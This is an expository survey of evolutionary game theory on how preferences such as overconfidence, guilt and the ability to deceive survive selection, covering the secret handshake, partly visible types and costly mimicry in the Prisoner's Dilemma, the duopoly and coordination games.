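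Overconfidence succeeds here partly because selection in the model depends only on average profit, which rational traders don't maximize. They dislike risk and pass up some profitable trades. Overconfidence offsets some of this caution. If overconfident traders knew how large the signal's errors were, they would not think their larger profits worth the risk. Hirshleifer and Luo defend using profit by arguing that traders who copy each other can estimate a strategy's profit more easily than its risk.

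Kyle and Wang's result requires that a trader's known beliefs can change what a rival does. Among traders who can't influence each other, the outcome depends on what selection favors and which bets are available. If types spread according to average profit, a bold trader can gain from risks that a rational trader refuses. But large losses on false beliefs eventually outweigh the gains if traders reinvest their own winnings in complete markets.

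### Dealers and laboratory traders

Like the optimist in the duopoly, Kyle and Wang's overconfident trader would lose his advantage if he learned from disappointing results. Hirshleifer and Luo point to evidence that people credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures, which can keep them overconfident even if they lose money. The presence of overconfident people in a market therefore does not by itself show that overconfidence is profitable.

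Oberlechner and Osler, in *Overconfidence in Currency Markets*, tested whether losses drive out overconfident traders. Currency dealers trade daily and have strong financial reasons to be accurate, but they are overconfident, and experienced dealers are as overconfident as newcomers. If losses removed overconfident dealers, the veterans should be more realistic. Their overconfidence might be profitable, or it might cost them too little to end their careers. Dealers who survive might also become more confident as others leave.

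*Overconfidence and Market Performance*, by Wang, Friedman and Bowen, uses a laboratory market to examine profits more closely. Participants traded an asset that would pay either 300 or 100, with equal probability. Each participant first received private signals, some correct 60 percent of the time and others 80 percent, and then stated how likely they thought each outcome was. If two of the weaker signals agreed, the outcome they indicated had a probability of about 69 percent, so someone who answered 85 percent was overconfident.

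Among experienced traders, overconfidence raised profits in some of the markets where participants knew how accurate everyone's signals were. It lowered profits when they knew only how accurate their own were, which Wang and colleagues consider the most realistic case. In Kyle and Wang's model, the advantage also depends on what rivals know, but participants in this experiment learned about the quality of each other's signals, not about each other's overconfidence. Overconfident participants didn't trade more often than the others, so the experiment offers little support for the idea that they profit by trading more aggressively. Taking part in the market didn't systematically change how overconfident people were.

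## The Prisoner's Dilemma when every preference can arise and is visible

In the models so far, the analyst decided which preferences could compete. The duopoly contained only optimists and pessimists, or only altruists and spiteful people. If only degrees of optimism compete, one of them will win, even if a person with quite different tastes would have beaten every optimist. Tu and Juang (2018) report in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* that the economist Larry Samuelson considered the indirect approach incomplete partly for this reason.

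Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) removed the restriction in *Evolution of Preferences*. They study symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions, played by randomly matched members of a large population. A preference can be any utility function over the outcomes, where an outcome is a pair of actions. Before playing, the two players see each other's utility functions. (Dekel and colleagues also study hidden and partly visible preferences, which come up in the next section.)

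Their best-known application is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with material payoffs such as these:

| Your action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two payoff maximizers defect and earn 1 each. Mutual cooperation is the efficient outcome and gives each of them 3. The game has four outcomes, and any assignment of four numbers to them is a preference. These preferences include familiar ones, such as altruism, and odd ones, such as a wish to be betrayed or indifference to the outcome.

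### What counts as stable

Dekel and colleagues apply their test to a configuration, which specifies the preferences in the population, their shares, and how each type plays against every other type. The configuration has to specify play because some pairs have several equilibria. For example, two people who each want to do whatever the other does are in equilibrium if both cooperate or if both defect.

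The test works as follows:

1. All types in the population must earn the same average material payoff.
2. A small group with some other preference enters. The incumbents go on playing each other as before, while meetings that involve a newcomer can settle on any equilibrium.
3. The configuration is stable if, whatever the newcomers' preference, they earn no more than any incumbent in any of these equilibria, as long as the group is small enough.

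The definition allows newcomers to earn as much as incumbents, so they don't have to die out. Alger and Weibull's definition requires incumbents to earn strictly more, which would be impossible here because some newcomer can always behave exactly as an incumbent does. The test is demanding in another respect, since a single equilibrium that favors the newcomers makes a configuration unstable.

### Why inefficient populations fail

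A population is stable if everyone plays an action that is efficient and forms a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who switches alone earns less. For example, suppose two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes after stag alone gets nothing. If everyone loves hunting stag and always does it, a newcomer who hunts hare earns 3 instead of 5. A newcomer who hunts stag earns 5 with the incumbents and can't earn more than 5 with other newcomers, because 5 is the efficient payoff.

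More surprisingly, no inefficient configuration is stable. Suppose all the hunters go after hare and earn 3. This is also a strict equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to stag alone would get nothing. Then a few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes. Every action is a best reply for them, so one possible equilibrium is that they hunt hare with the incumbents and stag with each other. The incumbents have no reason to change, because hare is still their best reply to hare. The newcomers earn 3 from the incumbents and 5 from each other, so they do better on average than the incumbents, who earn 3 from everyone.

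The same construction works against any population that plays a single inefficient strategy. The newcomers play that strategy against the incumbents and the efficient one among themselves. Dekel and colleagues extend the result to populations with several types and show that in a stable configuration both players get the efficient payoff in every meeting, whatever their types.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of payoff maximizers is therefore unstable. If newcomers of this kind make up 1 percent of the population, they earn 1 against payoff maximizers, whom they meet 99 percent of the time, and 3 against each other. Their average is 1.02, compared with 1 for the payoff maximizers. If their share is s, they earn 1 + 2s on average. People who prefer to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors can invade in the same way, so newcomers don't have to be indifferent to everything.

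Arthur Robson introduced this kind of invader, which uses what he called the secret handshake, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). His agents inherit strategies instead of preferences. In games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, such as hunting hare and hunting stag, he added a mutant that carries a signal, at no loss of payoff, and checks whether its opponent carries it too. The mutants copy the residents' strategy against anyone without the signal and use the better strategy with each other. Wiseman and Yilankaya, in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that such mutants can invade a population of defectors even when the signal lowers their payoff.

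In Dekel and colleagues' model, the newcomers don't need a separate signal, because their visible preferences identify them. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, point out that this handshake isn't really secret. The incumbents can see that a newcomer is different, but their utility depends only on the actions taken, so the difference gives them no reason to act differently.

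The argument relies on a favorable choice of equilibrium. Newcomers who are indifferent to everything could equally well cooperate with defectors and earn 0. Newcomers who want to match the other player's action are safer, because defection is their only equilibrium with a payoff maximizer, but they might also defect with each other and earn the same as the defectors. The result shows that an inefficient population cannot resist a group of newcomers who manage to cooperate with each other.

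The advantage is also small at first, because random matching rarely brings two newcomers together. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect approach is incomplete unless it accounts for how preferences affect who meets whom. If the newcomers in the example could always find each other, they would earn 3 from the start instead of 1.02.

### Who can sustain cooperation

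A stable population in this Prisoner's Dilemma must cooperate, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in material payoffs, so the result about strict equilibria doesn't apply. The remaining question is which preferences let agents cooperate without being exploited.

Defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators. Cooperators earn 3 when they meet each other, but a defector among them earns 5 in nearly every meeting. The cooperators can see the defector's preferences, but they still cooperate because, given their own preferences, cooperation is the only best reply to any action.

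Conditional cooperators do better against defectors. Suppose an agent's subjective utility is its material payoff, except that it feels guilt worth g when it defects against a cooperator. Betrayal is then worth 5 − g to it instead of 5. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating gives it 3q and defecting gives it (5 − g)q + (1 − q). It is therefore willing to cooperate when

q(g − 1) ≥ 1.

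An agent with g = 3 cooperates as long as the other is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate. Two such agents can cooperate with each other, and they defect against known defectors. But a newcomer who cooperates exactly half the time can get their full cooperation, earning 3 half the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 4.

In general, a newcomer who cooperates just often enough to keep the incumbents cooperating earns 5 − 2q, where q is the lowest probability they accept:

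| Incumbents' guilt (g) | Lowest probability they accept | Newcomer's payoff against them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 4.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 2.25 | 80% | 3.40 |
| 2.1 | 91% | 3.18 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.00 |

The newcomers who exploit this tolerance can themselves be conditional cooperators, only stricter ones. Suppose that newcomers with a guilt of 2.25 enter a population whose members have a guilt of 3. When the two types meet, one equilibrium has the newcomer cooperating 50 percent of the time and the incumbent 80 percent, which leaves each indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The newcomer then earns 3.3 on average and the incumbent 1.8. The newcomers can also cooperate fully with each other and earn 3, as much as the incumbents earn among themselves. They therefore earn more than the incumbents whatever their share of the population, and can take it over. People with a guilt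 of 2.1 can displace them in turn, and so on.

The process stops at a guilt of exactly 2. Betraying a cooperator is then worth 3 to the agent, the same as cooperating, so the agent is willing to cooperate only if the other player is certain to cooperate. Incumbents defect against a newcomer who defects even occasionally, so that newcomer earns at most 1 from them. A newcomer who always cooperates with the incumbents earns at most 3 from them, and newcomers can't average more than 3 with each other. Newcomers therefore can't earn more than a population of this type whose members cooperate with each other.

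No other preference has this property. An agent that strictly preferred to cooperate with someone who was certain to cooperate would also cooperate with someone who was almost certain to, and that person could take advantage of it. An agent that wouldn't cooperate even with someone who was certain to cooperate couldn't reach the efficient outcome. Defectors could exploit an agent that was willing to cooperate with them.

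In the trust game, any amount of guilt above the threshold worked equally well, because the first mover had already acted by the time the second mover's guilt mattered. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players act at once, and the other player can exploit an agent who feels too much guilt, while an agent who feels even slightly too little defects against everyone.

That makes the stable type rather fragile, since it cooperates only if it is certain that the other agent will. If it thinks the other is only 99 percent likely to cooperate, cooperating gives it 2.97 and defecting gives it 2.98, so it defects. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium between two agents of this type, and a population that played it would be open to the secret handshake. An agent with a guilt of 2.1 would tolerate a 9 percent chance of defection, and a newcomer that exploited this tolerance would gain only 0.18 per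 meeting. If people occasionally make mistakes, a little tolerance could easily be worth that risk, but the basic model contains no such mistakes.

Mutual cooperation is also not always efficient in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a lone defector earned 8 instead of 5, the best common strategy would be to cooperate 75 percent of the time, which would earn each player 3.25 on average. No single preference makes that outcome stable. If agents prefer to cooperate with those who cooperate more than 75 percent of the time, a newcomer can cooperate 76 percent of the time, get their full cooperation, and earn about 4.2. If they prefer to cooperate with those who cooperate less than 75 percent of the time, a pure defector earns 8.

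### Hawks, doves and payoff maximizers

Dekel and colleagues also show that payoff maximizers cannot be part of a stable population in the Hawk-Dove game, where two players meet over a resource and each can fight for it (hawk) or not (dove). Suppose two doves share the resource and get 2 each, a hawk gets 4 against a dove, which gets nothing, and two hawks injure each other and get −1 each. The efficient outcome is for both to play dove.

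A payoff maximizer who expects the other player to play dove will play hawk, so two payoff maximizers who use the same strategy can't both always play dove. In equilibrium, each plays hawk two thirds of the time, and they earn an average of only 0.67. Since a stable population must earn the efficient payoff in every meeting, including those between two members of the same type, it can't contain even a small share of payoff maximizers.

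Payoff maximizers are also easy to exploit. A newcomer known to play hawk always gets 4 from a payoff maximizer, who yields because 0 is better than −1. A population can defend itself against this newcomer if its members play dove only with people who are certain to do the same, and otherwise play hawk. They would fight the known hawk and lose 1, whereas a payoff maximizer would yield and lose nothing. Like the vengeful responder in the ultimatum game, they give something up to punish the other side, but here others can see their preferences in advance, which deters would-be hawks.

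Payoff maximizers aren't always at a disadvantage. In the stag hunt, a population of them that hunts stag is stable because it gets the highest payoff in the game. They fail in the other two games because they exploit any partner who plays the efficient action.

### Efficiency instead of kindness

The stable type in the Prisoner's Dilemma is generous to reliable partners and harsh to everyone else, so it is neither altruistic nor spiteful in the sense of the earlier models. Selection favors whatever preference sustains the efficient outcome and prevents newcomers from doing better. An altruist who cared as much about the other's payoff as about its own would value being betrayed at 5 and mutual defection at 2, so it would cooperate with a known defector and lose out. A spiteful agent that subtracted half of the other's payoff from its own would defect against everyone. A population of such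 agents would earn 1 each, and newcomers using the handshake could invade it.

The duopoly seems to contradict this. In the earlier example with b = 0.5, Heifetz and colleagues found that selection produces optimists, who each choose 4.21 and earn 15.51. Each would earn 16.67 if they all chose 3.33.

The optimists survive because the model contains nobody who can perform the handshake. Suppose we add a few people who want only to choose the same action as the other player. When one of them meets an optimist, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 4.21, so each earns 15.51. When two of them meet, any common action is an equilibrium, including 3.33, which earns each 16.67. If they settle on that action, they earn more on average than the optimists and spread. Dekel and colleagues prove their theorem for games with finitely many actions, but the same invasion works here.

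An optimist or pessimist can't do this. An agent in Heifetz and colleagues' model needs a pessimistic bias of −1.67 to choose 3.33 with its own kind, but that bias affects all its meetings. It chooses 3.04 against the prevailing optimists and earns only 14.32, so it dies out long before it can benefit from meeting others like itself. The requirement that each pair of types have only one equilibrium also rules out a newcomer that has several equilibria with its own kind and can play the best of them.

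The handshake would also defeat the optimists in the duopoly. With b = −0.5, optimism raises everyone's payoff to 46.3, but the efficient payoff is 50. People who want to match the other's action would choose 7.27 with the optimists and could choose 10 with each other. The altruism that selection favors in that game also falls short of the efficient outcome, so it is vulnerable too.

Which result applies to a real population therefore depends on which variations can arise. If evolution or upbringing can only make people somewhat more or less optimistic, the duopoly calculation applies, and a wasteful bias can persist. If quite different goals also appear occasionally, an inefficient population is vulnerable to them.

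Efficiency also becomes a weaker requirement when the players come from different populations, such as buyers and sellers. Tu and Juang show that a stable outcome must then be Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could earn more without someone else earning less. Many divisions of a gain between buyers and sellers satisfy that condition. Every Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium is stable with two populations, but with three or more it can be unstable, because newcomers from several populations may gain by deviating together.

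### Caring who the other player is

Dekel and colleagues allow every preference over outcomes, but people may also care whom they are dealing with. Herold and Kuzmics leave the model almost unchanged but let an agent's preferences depend on the opponent's preferences, which removes the link between stability and efficiency.

Suppose that everyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma population cooperates half the time with their own kind but defects against anyone else. With their own kind, they prefer to do the opposite of what the other does, so their only symmetric equilibrium is a fifty-fifty mixture. They earn 2.25 each, well below the efficient payoff of 3. Newcomers can still cooperate with each other, but the incumbents now recognize them as different and defect, so newcomers earn at most 1 against incumbents. As long as newcomers are rare, their gains from cooperating with each other can't make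 up for this loss.

Herold and Kuzmics prove that, when preferences are visible or nearly so, selection can sustain any common strategy that earns more than players can guarantee themselves, which in this Prisoner's Dilemma means an average payoff above 1. The theory then predicts almost nothing about people's behavior except that they will treat outsiders differently from their own kind.

They also argue that the strict conditional cooperators are less secure than they appear. Imagine lookalikes who behave the same way toward everyone now in the population but would do anything to benefit a type X that doesn't yet exist. Until X appears, the lookalikes earn exactly as much as the original type, so they could replace it by chance. When X arrives, it can defect against them and earn 5 each time. The stag hunt is safe from this kind of drift because no newcomer can earn more than the efficient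 payoff. The lookalikes' preference is rather strange, but it can't be excluded from a model that allows every preference.

One way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that complicated behavior lowers an agent's payoff. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that an agent who performs the handshake must choose between equilibria depending on its opponent, which takes more mental resources than always playing the same action. Even a tiny reduction in payoff for this flexibility keeps the handshake out of a population that always plays the equilibrium action of the material game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, newcomers who make up a share s of the population gain 2s from cooperating with each other. If flexibility lowers their payoff by 0.05, their share shrinks whenever it is below 2.5 percent.

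The argument is strongest when incumbents are rigid, because they save the most by being simple. Payoff maximizers already work out a best reply to each opponent, and a conditional cooperator may not need to think much more than they do. Such a cost also stops only newcomers who arrive in very small numbers. A group that arrived together, or mostly dealt with its own members, could get past the 2.5 percent barrier.

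## Hidden, half-seen and faked preferences

A strict conditional cooperator has to know whom it is facing before it acts, and so does a newcomer who relies on the secret handshake. The results of the indirect evolutionary approach depend on some version of the assumption that people can see each other's preferences, which Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, calls the approach's primary difficulty. Without that assumption, most of the advantages described so far disappear.

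### When nobody can see

Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs and learn nothing about their partners before acting. Partners can't respond to preferences they can't see, so every agent faces the same mix of partners' actions, whatever its own preferences. Its material payoff then depends only on its own action. A payoff maximizer chooses the action that earns the most against that mix, so no other type can earn more. A distortion still has its direct effect, which is at best zero, but no longer has an indirect one.

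Suppose a common type chooses an action that earns less than the best one available. If a few payoff maximizers enter, they are too rare to change the population's average behavior much, so they earn more than that type and spread. A population can therefore be stable only if everyone's action is a best reply to its average behavior, which makes that average behavior a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs.

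Ely and Yilankaya established this result in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001). In the same year, Ok and Vega-Redondo found that payoff maximization is evolutionarily stable when preferences are hidden. Dekel and colleagues later confirmed the link to Nash equilibrium in a model that allows every possible preference.

Hiding types reverses the outcome in the duopoly. With b = 0.5 and visible types, a lone realist among optimists earns 15.44, while the optimists earn 15.51, because her partner sees that she will hold back and raises his action from 4.21 to 4.28. If he can't see her type, he stays at 4.21. She then chooses 3.95 and earns 15.58, so realists can invade.

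The argument needs a large population, because in a small group an agent can gain an advantage by hurting its neighbors, as vengeful responders do in the ultimatum game. It also needs random matching, because otherwise an agent's type may predict whom it meets. Finally, it assumes that distorted agents compete with true payoff maximizers. In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence can spread even when others can't observe it, because the unbiased contestants follow a rule that doesn't maximize their payoffs.

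Hidden preferences also protect bad equilibria. Suppose everyone in the earlier stag hunt goes after hare and earns 3, although each would earn 5 if they all hunted stag. Newcomers who can't recognize each other can't hunt stag only among themselves. If they hunt it in every meeting, they nearly always do so alone and get nothing. The same is true of any strict equilibrium, since a rare newcomer who acts differently earns less in nearly every meeting.

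### Different goals, same behavior

The result for hidden preferences lets us predict what people do, but not what they want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone defects when preferences are hidden. Payoff maximizers defect because it earns them more, spiteful people because it also hurts the other player, and conditional cooperators because they expect others to defect. They all earn 1, so selection does not favor any type over the others.

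Two distortions can also cancel out. Suppose one of the fishers on the lake overestimates the return on his effort by 0.5 and cares a quarter as much about his neighbor's payoff as about his own. His optimism makes him want to fish more and his altruism makes him want to fish less. When his neighbor puts in 4, the two effects are equal, so he also puts in 4 and earns 16, as a payoff maximizer would.

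Such a coincidence may not hold if conditions change. If a better stock of fish raised the 10 in the payoff formula to 12, payoff maximizers would put in 4.8 and this fisher would put in 4.75. He would lose only about 0.0025, but preferences that mimic payoff maximization in just one game would be less likely to persist in a population that faced many.

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, cite two models in which hidden distortions survive for other reasons. Frenkel, Heller and Teper drop the assumption that types with higher payoffs always grow faster, and find that several biases can persist together because each roughly compensates for the errors of the others. Gamba replaces Nash equilibrium with a weaker condition that requires people's beliefs to be right only about what they observe. In a game with several moves, a player may then keep a false belief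 about how others would respond to a move she never makes.

### Recognizing a partner some of the time

People usually know something about each other, so partial visibility is more realistic than full visibility or none. Dekel and colleagues assume that each player learns the other's preferences with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each type is. They find that even a very small p can upset a strict equilibrium.

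A coordination game with these material payoffs is an example:

| Your action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 |

Everyone playing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing B. Suppose the population is stuck at B, where each player earns 2. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes. They play A when they recognize another newcomer and B otherwise. The incumbents still always face B, so they have no reason to change, and the newcomers earn 2 against them.

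When two newcomers meet, there are four possibilities:

| Who recognizes the other | Probability | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | p² | 6 |
| Only you | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Only your partner | p(1 − p) | 5 |
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 2 |

Newcomers earn an average of 2 + p + 3p² from each other, which is more than 2 for any p above zero. If they recognize each other 10 percent of the time, for example, they average 2.13. Newcomers and incumbents both earn 2 in every other match, so the bad equilibrium is unstable however rarely people learn each other's type.

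This depends on what happens when only one newcomer recognizes the other. The pair then earns 5 in total, compared with 4 if both played B, so one-sided recognition still raises newcomers' average payoff. In the stag hunt, one-sided recognition leaves one hunter with nothing and the other with 3, which is 3 less in total than if both hunted hare. Newcomers in the stag hunt earn an average of 3 − 3p + 5p² from each other, which exceeds the 3 they would each get from hare only if p is above 60 percent.

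The advantage can also be very small. In the coordination game, if p is 10 percent and newcomers make up 1 percent of the population, they earn about 0.0013 more than the incumbents. In a real population, luck could easily outweigh that difference.

### Rare signals and wrong signals

In this example, people seldom learn a partner's type, but they are never wrong when they do. Pardo (2015), *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences*, traced the instability to this perfect accuracy. The published version, Pardo (2017), *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proves that however often people receive signals of a partner's type, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable if those signals are almost uninformative.

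To see why mistakes matter, suppose everyone in the coordination game gets a signal about their partner's type. With probability q, the signal shows the partner's true type. Otherwise, it shows the type of someone picked at random from the population. Newcomers make up a small share s of the population.

A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability s, and gains about q + 3q² in such a meeting. It nearly always meets an incumbent instead, and mistakes the incumbent for a newcomer with probability (1 − q)s. It then plays A against B and gets 0 instead of 2. Its average gain from using the handshake is therefore about

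s[q + 3q² − 2(1 − q)].

Both parts shrink in proportion to s, so rarity doesn't determine whether the newcomers gain. They gain only if q is above about 46 percent. If signals arrive less often, the handshake succeeds less often, and the required accuracy rises toward 67 percent. Below 46 percent, newcomers lose however often signals arrive, and the population stays at B.

A small chance of knowing a partner's type for certain can do more to sustain preferences that depart from payoff maximization than an unreliable signal that is always available. This makes it hard to apply the theory to human faces, which people see all the time but read imperfectly.

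### Why cooperation needs certainty

Dekel and colleagues found that in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a cooperative population is stable when players always observe each other's preferences, but not when the probability of observing them is anything below 1.

With full visibility, the only type that could sustain cooperation had a guilt of exactly 2. It cooperates only if it is certain that its partner will. If people sometimes fail to learn their partner's type, a few defectors entering a population of this type are enough to end all cooperation. An incumbent who can't identify its partner can't be certain that the partner will cooperate, so it defects. Incumbents who recognize each other also defect, because neither can be certain that the other has recognized it.

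Incumbents who felt more guilt would tolerate such doubts, but newcomers could then exploit that tolerance, as they can when preferences are fully visible.

Defection isn't stable either if people sometimes identify a partner with certainty. Newcomers who cooperate when they recognize each other, and defect otherwise, earn 1 + 3p − p² among themselves, which exceeds 1 for any p above zero. So for every p strictly between 0 and 1, universal cooperation and universal defection are both unstable. Heifetz and colleagues explain that stable outcomes may not exist here because stability requires efficiency when preferences are visible and Nash equilibrium when they are hidden, and the two requirements conflict. With signals as poor as those in Pardo's theorem, defection becomes stable again because it is a strict equilibrium.

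### A bias that fades gradually

Optimism in the duopoly is much less sensitive to what people can see. Heifetz and colleagues let types be visible in some meetings and hidden in the rest. If types are hidden in a fraction ρ of meetings, the population converges to a bias of

2(1 − ρ)b²a / (8 + 4b − 2b² − ρb³).

The same formula applies to agents who sometimes have no effect on each other. With a = 10 and b = 0.5, the bias again falls from 0.53 to 0.26 if half of all meetings are hidden, and to 0.05 if nine in ten are. In both cases, a biased agent sometimes lowers its own payoff by distorting its action without getting a favorable response.

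When players see each other's types less often, a biased player gains less from the other player's response to the bias. But if the bias is small enough, that gain still exceeds the payoff the player loses directly by acting on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can't depart from payoff maximization by a similarly small amount.

Heifetz and colleagues also studied noisy signals. Each agent in the duopoly sees the other's bias plus a random error of limited size. The two play a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each chooses its best action given what it believes after seeing the signal. Biases again don't die out. In a working version of the paper, Heifetz and colleagues show that if the initial biases lie within a large enough bounded interval, the population converges to the same 0.53 as under full visibility.

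Because the errors are limited in size, some signals show for certain that a person is not a realist. If errors could be of any size and were all equally likely, signals would carry no information and realism would be stable.

Unlike the theorem for visible preferences, these results don't extend to almost every game. Games with incomplete information, in which players are unsure of each other's preferences, typically have a continuum of Bayesian equilibria, so they raise the same difficulty as interactions that continue indefinitely. Heifetz and colleagues chose the duopoly because it has only one equilibrium.

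### The problem of mimics

Mimicry differs from noise, which makes people sometimes misread an honest signal, because a mimic sends a false signal for its own benefit. Samuelson argues that whenever a population's preferences differ from material payoffs, an agent would do better by faking the signs of those preferences while maximizing its material payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mimic that passes for a conditional cooperator earns 5 against each real one, compared with 3 if it cooperated. Among the duopoly's optimists, a realist who passes for an optimist earns 15.58 instead of 15.51, the same as if types were hidden. As mimics spread, the sign becomes a worse predictor of behavior, and people stop responding to it. Those who really have the preference then still lose payoff directly by acting on it, but no longer gain from how others respond.

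Samuelson says that "all bets are off" once signals can evolve separately from preferences. In 2004 he considered models of that kind an interesting open problem. In a 2011 passage that Heller and Mohlin quote, Robson and Samuelson address the usual argument for assuming that preferences are visible, which is that a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes gives feelings away. They reply that evolution also produced these signs and their connection to the feelings. Animals mimic each other, and people mislead others about their intentions, so "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible." They consider the indirect approach incomplete until a single model covers the evolution of preferences, signals and reactions to signals.

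The objection shows that a model must include mimics to establish the value of a visible conscience, but not that mimics always win. With mimics included, the outcome depends on how much being a mimic lowers an agent's payoff.

### Paying to exaggerate

Frank answered, as Heifetz and colleagues summarize it, that a mutant who could consciously control blushing and similar reactions might lie without being caught, but would also react more slowly to predators and enemies.

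They add a penalty for faking to the duopoly. Each agent has a real bias t and displays a bias m, and both evolve. The display lowers the agent's payoff by c(m − t)², so an agent that shows its real bias loses nothing, and doubling the gap between m and t quadruples the loss.

Others respond to the average bias of people with the same display. An agent's real bias therefore has no effect on how others treat it, and matters only in two ways. It distorts the agent's action, which costs t²/4, and it determines how far the display is from the truth. For a given display, the real bias with the lowest total cost is

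t = 4cm / (1 + 4c).

When c is 1, agents really have 80 percent of the optimism they display. When c is 0.1, they have 29 percent. With a = 10 and b = 0.5, the population converges to these values:

| Cost of faking (c) | Optimism displayed | Real optimism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

As the payoff penalty for faking falls, the optimism people display hardly changes, but their real bias shrinks toward zero. People aren't fooled, because they learn how much optimism usually lies behind a given display. They exaggerate anyway, since someone who displayed less would seem less optimistic than she is. If faking carried no penalty, others would ignore the displays, and behavior would converge to a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Heifetz and colleagues attribute that argument to Acemoglu and Yildiz.

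A visible distortion can therefore survive some mimicry. But how much of the distortion survives depends on how much payoff mimics lose by faking it, and the model takes that loss as given.

### When the ability to deceive also evolves

Heller and Mohlin moved further toward the model that Robson and Samuelson had asked for. In their model, each agent has a preference over outcomes and a level of cognitive sophistication. Agents meet at random in a large population and play a symmetric game with a finite number of actions.

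The lowest level does not reduce an agent's payoff, and each higher level reduces it by more than the last. Heller and Mohlin give a biological reason, that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a social one, that learning to deceive leaves less time to learn other skills.

When two agents with different levels of sophistication meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with a probability that depends on their levels. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences perfectly and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses its best reply to that false belief. If deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

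In games without ties between payoffs, a stable population must play efficiently in every meeting, meaning that the two players maximize their total payoff. The first step of the proof is that each type plays efficiently with its own kind. If one didn't, newcomers of the same level could use the secret handshake, copying its behavior toward everyone else but playing efficiently with each other. The second step is that different types also play efficiently with each other. If they did worse together than with their own kind, a type that became slightly more common by chance would meet its own kind more often, earn more and keep growing.

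Everyone in a stable population also has the lowest level of sophistication. Since they all play the same efficient actions, nobody gains from being able to deceive, and greater sophistication would only lower an agent's payoff.

The remaining question is whether a deceiver could invade such a population. Heller and Mohlin answer it for games with a punishment action, one that keeps the other player below the efficient payoff whatever that player does. Defection does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They compare two quantities:

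- the deviation gain, which is the most that a player can gain by departing from the efficient outcome alone;
- the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of a level divided by its probability of deceiving someone at the lowest level, taken for whichever level makes this ratio smallest.

The efficient outcome is stable if and only if the deviation gain is smaller than the effective cost.

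In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the deviation gain is 2. Suppose level 2 costs 0.5 and deceives 20 percent of the time, while level 3 costs 1.2 and deceives 80 percent of the time. A newcomer at level 2 earns 5 in a fifth of its meetings and 3 in the rest, so after costs it averages 2.9, less than the incumbents' 3. A newcomer at level 3 averages 3.4 after costs and invades. The ratios of cost to deception probability are 2.5 for level 2 and 1.5 for level 3. The effective cost is the lower ratio, 1.5, which is less than the deviation gain, so cooperation isn't stable. If level 3 cost 1.8 instead, its ratio would be 2.25 and cooperation would survive.

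When the ability to deceive lowers an agent's payoff too little, no stable population exists in this game, because any stable population would have to cooperate. The theorem doesn't describe what happens instead. Heller and Mohlin suggest that an arms race in cleverness, which some biologists believe enlarged the human brain, would have to occur outside equilibrium or in special games. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, they construct a stable population in which several levels of cleverness coexist and the cleverer agents' extra winnings only offset the payoff they lose by being cleverer.

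### How far this answers the objection

In Heller and Mohlin's model, as Samuelson feared, preferences that support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't last if anyone can become a convincing mimic with almost no loss of payoff. But while a population can remain stuck hunting hare when preferences are hidden, it can't in this model, however easy deception is, because newcomers of equal sophistication still recognize each other and can switch to stag.

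That conclusion depends on agents of the same level seeing each other's preferences perfectly, an assumption Samuelson would question. Heller and Mohlin call it seemingly mild and stress how much depends on it. They note that their main results also hold if agents have a small enough probability of deceiving equals or superiors. A population of equally good liars who can't see each other's preferences doesn't meet that condition.

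Heller and Mohlin's assumptions about deception are less favorable to honesty. Victims never learn to distrust a convincing story, even if no one in the population ever acts as the story claims. Heller and Mohlin defend this by saying that different liars tell different stories, so nobody hears enough similar ones to learn from them. They expect the populations they found stable to stay stable if deception were weaker, but they haven't proved it. They also treat the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception as a single trait. In the trust game, by contrast, people paid to detect a conscience and had no way to fake one.

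### What keeps a sign believable

The safest signs of a preference are those that nobody would gain by faking. A person who appears to love hunting stag but goes after hare earns 3 instead of 5. No departure from hunting stag together would earn him more, so the deviation gain is zero and his partner can believe what she sees, even if faking does not itself lower his payoff. Heller and Mohlin prove more generally that an efficient outcome that is also a Nash equilibrium is stable, however much or little deception lowers the deceiver's payoff.

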